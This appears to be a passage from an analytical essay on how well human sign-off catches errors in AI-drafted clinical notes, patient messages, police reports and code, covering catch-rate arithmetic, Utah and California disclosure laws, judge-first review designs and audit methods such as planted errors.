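*e*(1 − *c*) < *u*.

At the catch rate of about one third that Biro and colleagues found, the signed version is worse than unaided work if the draft has more than 1.5 times as many errors as unaided work. The transcriptionists and physicians together removed about 96% of clinically significant errors, and at that rate the draft could have up to 22 times as many. Zhou and colleagues provide a rough figure for unaided work from an earlier study, in which typed notes had 0.45 errors of any kind per 100 words, compared with 0.3 in the signed notes.

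An organisation usually knows neither *e* nor *c*. At most, it can count the corrections reviewers make, which is *e* × *c*. The table uses invented numbers to show how little the organisation can learn from this count.

| Errors in 1,000 drafts | Catch rate | Corrections | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 12 | 8 |
| 40 | 30% | 12 | 28 |
| 120 | 10% | 12 | 108 |

The reviewers make 12 corrections in each arrangement, but if unaided work would contain 50 errors, the first two arrangements are better than working without AI and the third is much worse. The same problem affects surveys of users. *Ambient AI in primary care*, a 2026 survey of British general practitioners, found that 41% of those who used AI for their notes said they corrected nearly all of the notes, and 16% said they corrected 10% or less. The second group may have better drafts, or may check less.

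Better AI drafts can make signed documents more accurate while making human approval less informative. Suppose an old model makes 200 errors in 1,000 documents, with no more than one per document, and reviewers catch 60% of them, which leaves 80. A new model makes 20 errors, but reviewers now find errors so rarely that their attention drifts and they catch only 30%, which leaves 14. Review used to lower the chance that a document contained an error from 20% to 8%. It now lowers it only from 2% to 1.4%, so anyone who trusts the signed documents is mostly trusting the model.

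Approving every draft is reasonable while the model stays good. But if an update introduces a new kind of error, reviewers who are used to approving everything will miss most instances of it. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors in their simulation may have become less vigilant in a similar way, because 14 of the 18 drafts contained no planted error.

### Laws on AI-drafted police reports

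Two American states require by law that a human sign off on AI-written police reports. Police can now buy software that turns body camera audio into a written report. The most widely used product is Axon's Draft One.

The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which took effect in May 2025, requires a disclaimer on any report that AI wrote wholly or partly. The author must also certify that they have read the report and reviewed it for accuracy. Police agencies don't have to keep the AI's draft.

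California's SB 524 took effect on 1 January 2026, as Police1 reports. The copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 524* sets out four main requirements:

- The report must name every AI program used and state that AI wrote it fully or in part.
- The officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct.
- The agency must keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the report.
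- The agency must keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which video or audio footage it drew on.

The officer in California therefore vouches for the facts, while the author in Utah vouches for having checked them. Neither signature shows how carefully the person read the draft. California's audit trail doesn't have to record how long the review took or whether the officer watched the footage again. The law also sets no penalty of its own for breaking these rules.

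Supporters of SB 524 argue that courts need to know where a report came from. Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association warned, in a statement from the California State Senate, that police narratives often become "the default truth" even when they contain errors or biases. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues that a retained draft lets judges, defence lawyers and auditors see which parts the officer wrote, which they couldn't do before the law. An earlier EFF investigation found that Axon's Draft One deleted its draft when the officer closed the window, and Axon said this was by design.

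In the group's example of a possible error, a person talking to the police says "yeah" repeatedly just to show that they are listening, and the software might report this as agreement or even a confession. An officer who read the draft without checking the source could easily accept that version. By contrast, no officer would sign the report from Heber City, Utah, in which background audio from *The Princess and the Frog* led the software to write that an officer had turned into a frog.

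The main argument for the software is that it saves time. A Heber City sergeant said it saved six to eight hours a week. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) collects evidence that it doesn't always do so. In Lafayette, Indiana, officers testing Form One, a simpler Axon product that fills in forms, complained of wrong names and number plates. One said a form that used to take 30 seconds now took three minutes. Those officers were at least catching the errors, which were probably frequent enough to keep them alert.

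Retaining drafts also has drawbacks. Agencies must store the drafts and may have to disclose them, and a defence lawyer could use an error in a draft to attack the final report even though the officer had corrected it. Under SB 524, a draft does not count as the officer's statement, which partly addresses this problem.

A more basic limitation is that a retained draft shows what the officer changed, but not what the officer would have written without it. If the AI omits something a suspect said and the officer doesn't notice, the statement will be missing from both the draft and the signed report. Only someone who watches the footage could then find the omission.

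There is little public evidence on compliance so far. The table of contents of Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) lists a report on the retention of original AI drafts, so the product can apparently now keep them. San Diego's police department banned AI-written reports earlier in 2026, but in July it asked companies for information about tools that would help officers write them (McWhinney, 2026, *San Diego Police Department Is Weighing Using AI to Write Police Reports*). In Arizona, which neither law covers, Maricopa County prosecutors emailed police agencies in November about disclosing AI use in their narratives (Grigg, 2026, *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*). None of these sources shows how often officers disclose AI use or how closely they check the drafts.

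### Judging before seeing the draft

One way to help reviewers catch more errors is to have them make their own judgement before they see the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two related designs with 199 people who made decisions about food with an AI's help. In one design, people decided first and could then change their answer. Another showed the AI's suggestion after a delay, and the third showed it only on request. Taken together, the three designs led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions than when they saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance on the AI most.

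Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested the idea on nineteen veterinary radiologists looking for abnormalities in X-ray images. The radiologists saw the AI's findings either from the start or only after recording a provisional answer. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. Answering first did not lengthen the task, which surprised the researchers. However, when radiologists who had answered first disagreed with the AI, they were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion.

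Judging first therefore makes reviewers less likely to follow the AI both when it is wrong and when it is right, and the second effect matters more as drafts improve. If 900 of 1,000 drafts are right, and judging first leads reviewers to reject an extra 20% of the wrong drafts and an extra 5% of the right ones, they catch 20 more wrong drafts but also reject 45 more right ones. That tradeoff may be worthwhile when a wrong draft could miss a blood clot and a needless second look does little harm, but not for routine appointment messages.

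Both experiments used short decisions. Writing a whole reply before seeing the draft would defeat the draft's purpose, but a reviewer can first record only the points that matter most. A doctor who reads the parent's message and notes "could be ketoacidosis, needs to be seen today" would find it hard to approve a reply about stomach bugs. For topics on which clinicians differ, Seegmiller and colleagues similarly suggest replacing the drafted text with a prompt about what to cover.

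### Measuring the catch rate

Judging first may improve the review, but it doesn't tell an organisation how good the review is. For that, someone has to produce an independent version of the same work. Because this is expensive, it makes sense only for a sample:

1. The organisation picks documents at random and keeps the AI's first drafts.
2. The usual reviewers edit and sign the drafts without knowing which documents are in the sample.
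3. Other people do the same tasks from the source material, without seeing the drafts.
4. A judge compares the three versions without knowing who produced them, and marks the errors in each.

This provides every number in the inequality. If the judge finds 40 errors in the drafts, 16 of them still in the signed documents, and 25 errors in the independent versions, the catch rate is 60% and sign-off leaves fewer errors than unaided work. The independent version is essential because using the signed documents as the standard would inflate the drafts' score, as happened with parsers scored on labels that people had corrected.

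Such an audit would be possible for police reports in California, where first drafts are retained and the footage can serve as the source. It would be harder for messages to patients, because clinicians differ so much. Two clinicians' replies matched on about a quarter of their content, and they agreed even less about whether to tell the patient what to do if things got worse. The comparison has to focus on differences that could change what happens to the patient, because a judge who counted every difference as an error would find errors everywhere.

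Sampling also becomes less practical as drafts improve. If 4% of drafts contain an error, a sample of 200 will include about eight. If reviewers catch four of them, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 84%. Measuring a catch rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 errors, or about 2,400 independent versions.

Planting errors requires far fewer documents. An organisation inserts 96 known errors into otherwise ordinary drafts, counts how many the reviewers remove, and corrects the rest before anyone uses the documents. That last step has to be reliable, since a planted error that reached a patient or a court could do harm.

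The simulation by Biro and colleagues was in effect an audit of this kind. It produced about 80 tests (20 doctors and four errors), but four different errors are too few to show much about how doctors would handle others. Planted errors must resemble the ones the AI really makes, including omissions and claims that sound plausible. If they are too obvious, as a wrong name might be, the measured catch rate will be too high. The rate will also be too high if planted errors are much more common than real ones, because reviewers who keep finding mistakes pay more attention. That extra attention is useful, but the measured rate then applies only while the audit continues.

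The two methods work best together. Independent versions show which errors the AI makes and how often, and the organisation can then plant more errors of those kinds to measure how many its reviewers catch. None of the studies of patient messages, clinical notes or police reports tried this combination, so the case for it rests on the arithmetic.

### Code at AI developers

At AI developers, models now write most of the code, and people or other models review it. Suppose 1,000 changes contain 100 errors. A person who catches half of them leaves 50. If a model reviews the code first and catches 70, and the person still catches half of the remainder, 15 errors are left. If the person instead relies on the model's review and catches only a tenth of the remainder, 27 are left. Adding the model helps in both cases, but in the second the person catches only three errors. The code-review experiment,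 in which developers added little to ChatGPT's findings, suggests that the second case is realistic.

The number of changes matters as well as the error rate. If models let a developer make ten times as many changes and each contains half as many errors, the total number of errors is five times as high. The same reviewers also have a tenth of the time for each change, unless they leave some changes entirely to models.

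Forming a judgment first takes fairly little effort when reviewing code. Before opening a change or an AI's review of it, the reviewer can read the request and write down which cases are likely to cause trouble and what tests should cover them. A reviewer who did this for the nurses' program might well think of the night when the clocks go back.

Independent versions are also easier to produce than in medicine, because a model can write a second program from the same instructions and a computer can run both on the same inputs. Wherever the outputs differ, at least one program is wrong. If the second program stores full dates in universal time, its output will differ from the first program's for the autumn night shift, if the inputs include one. Since models share many errors, two AI-written programs may instead produce the same wrong total, so a person should write some of the second versions.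 This is feasible for a small function but not for a large system, so developers would have to sample pieces of the code.

The developer can test reviewers, both people and models, by planting a known bug in a proposed change and recording whether the reviewer objects. An automatic block keeps the change out of the product either way. A model can take this test thousands of times, but people can take it far less often and may start looking for the usual kinds of planted bug at the expense of others. Bugs from a project's history, like those Yang and colleagues used, are more realistic, though a model may have seen the fixes in its training data.

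Developers that train new models on answers that earlier models revised, as Anthropic did with harmful replies, have another reason to measure what their reviewers miss. If reviewers approve a flawed answer or program and it enters the training data, the next model may learn the flaw and reproduce it in work where no one can see the original draft.
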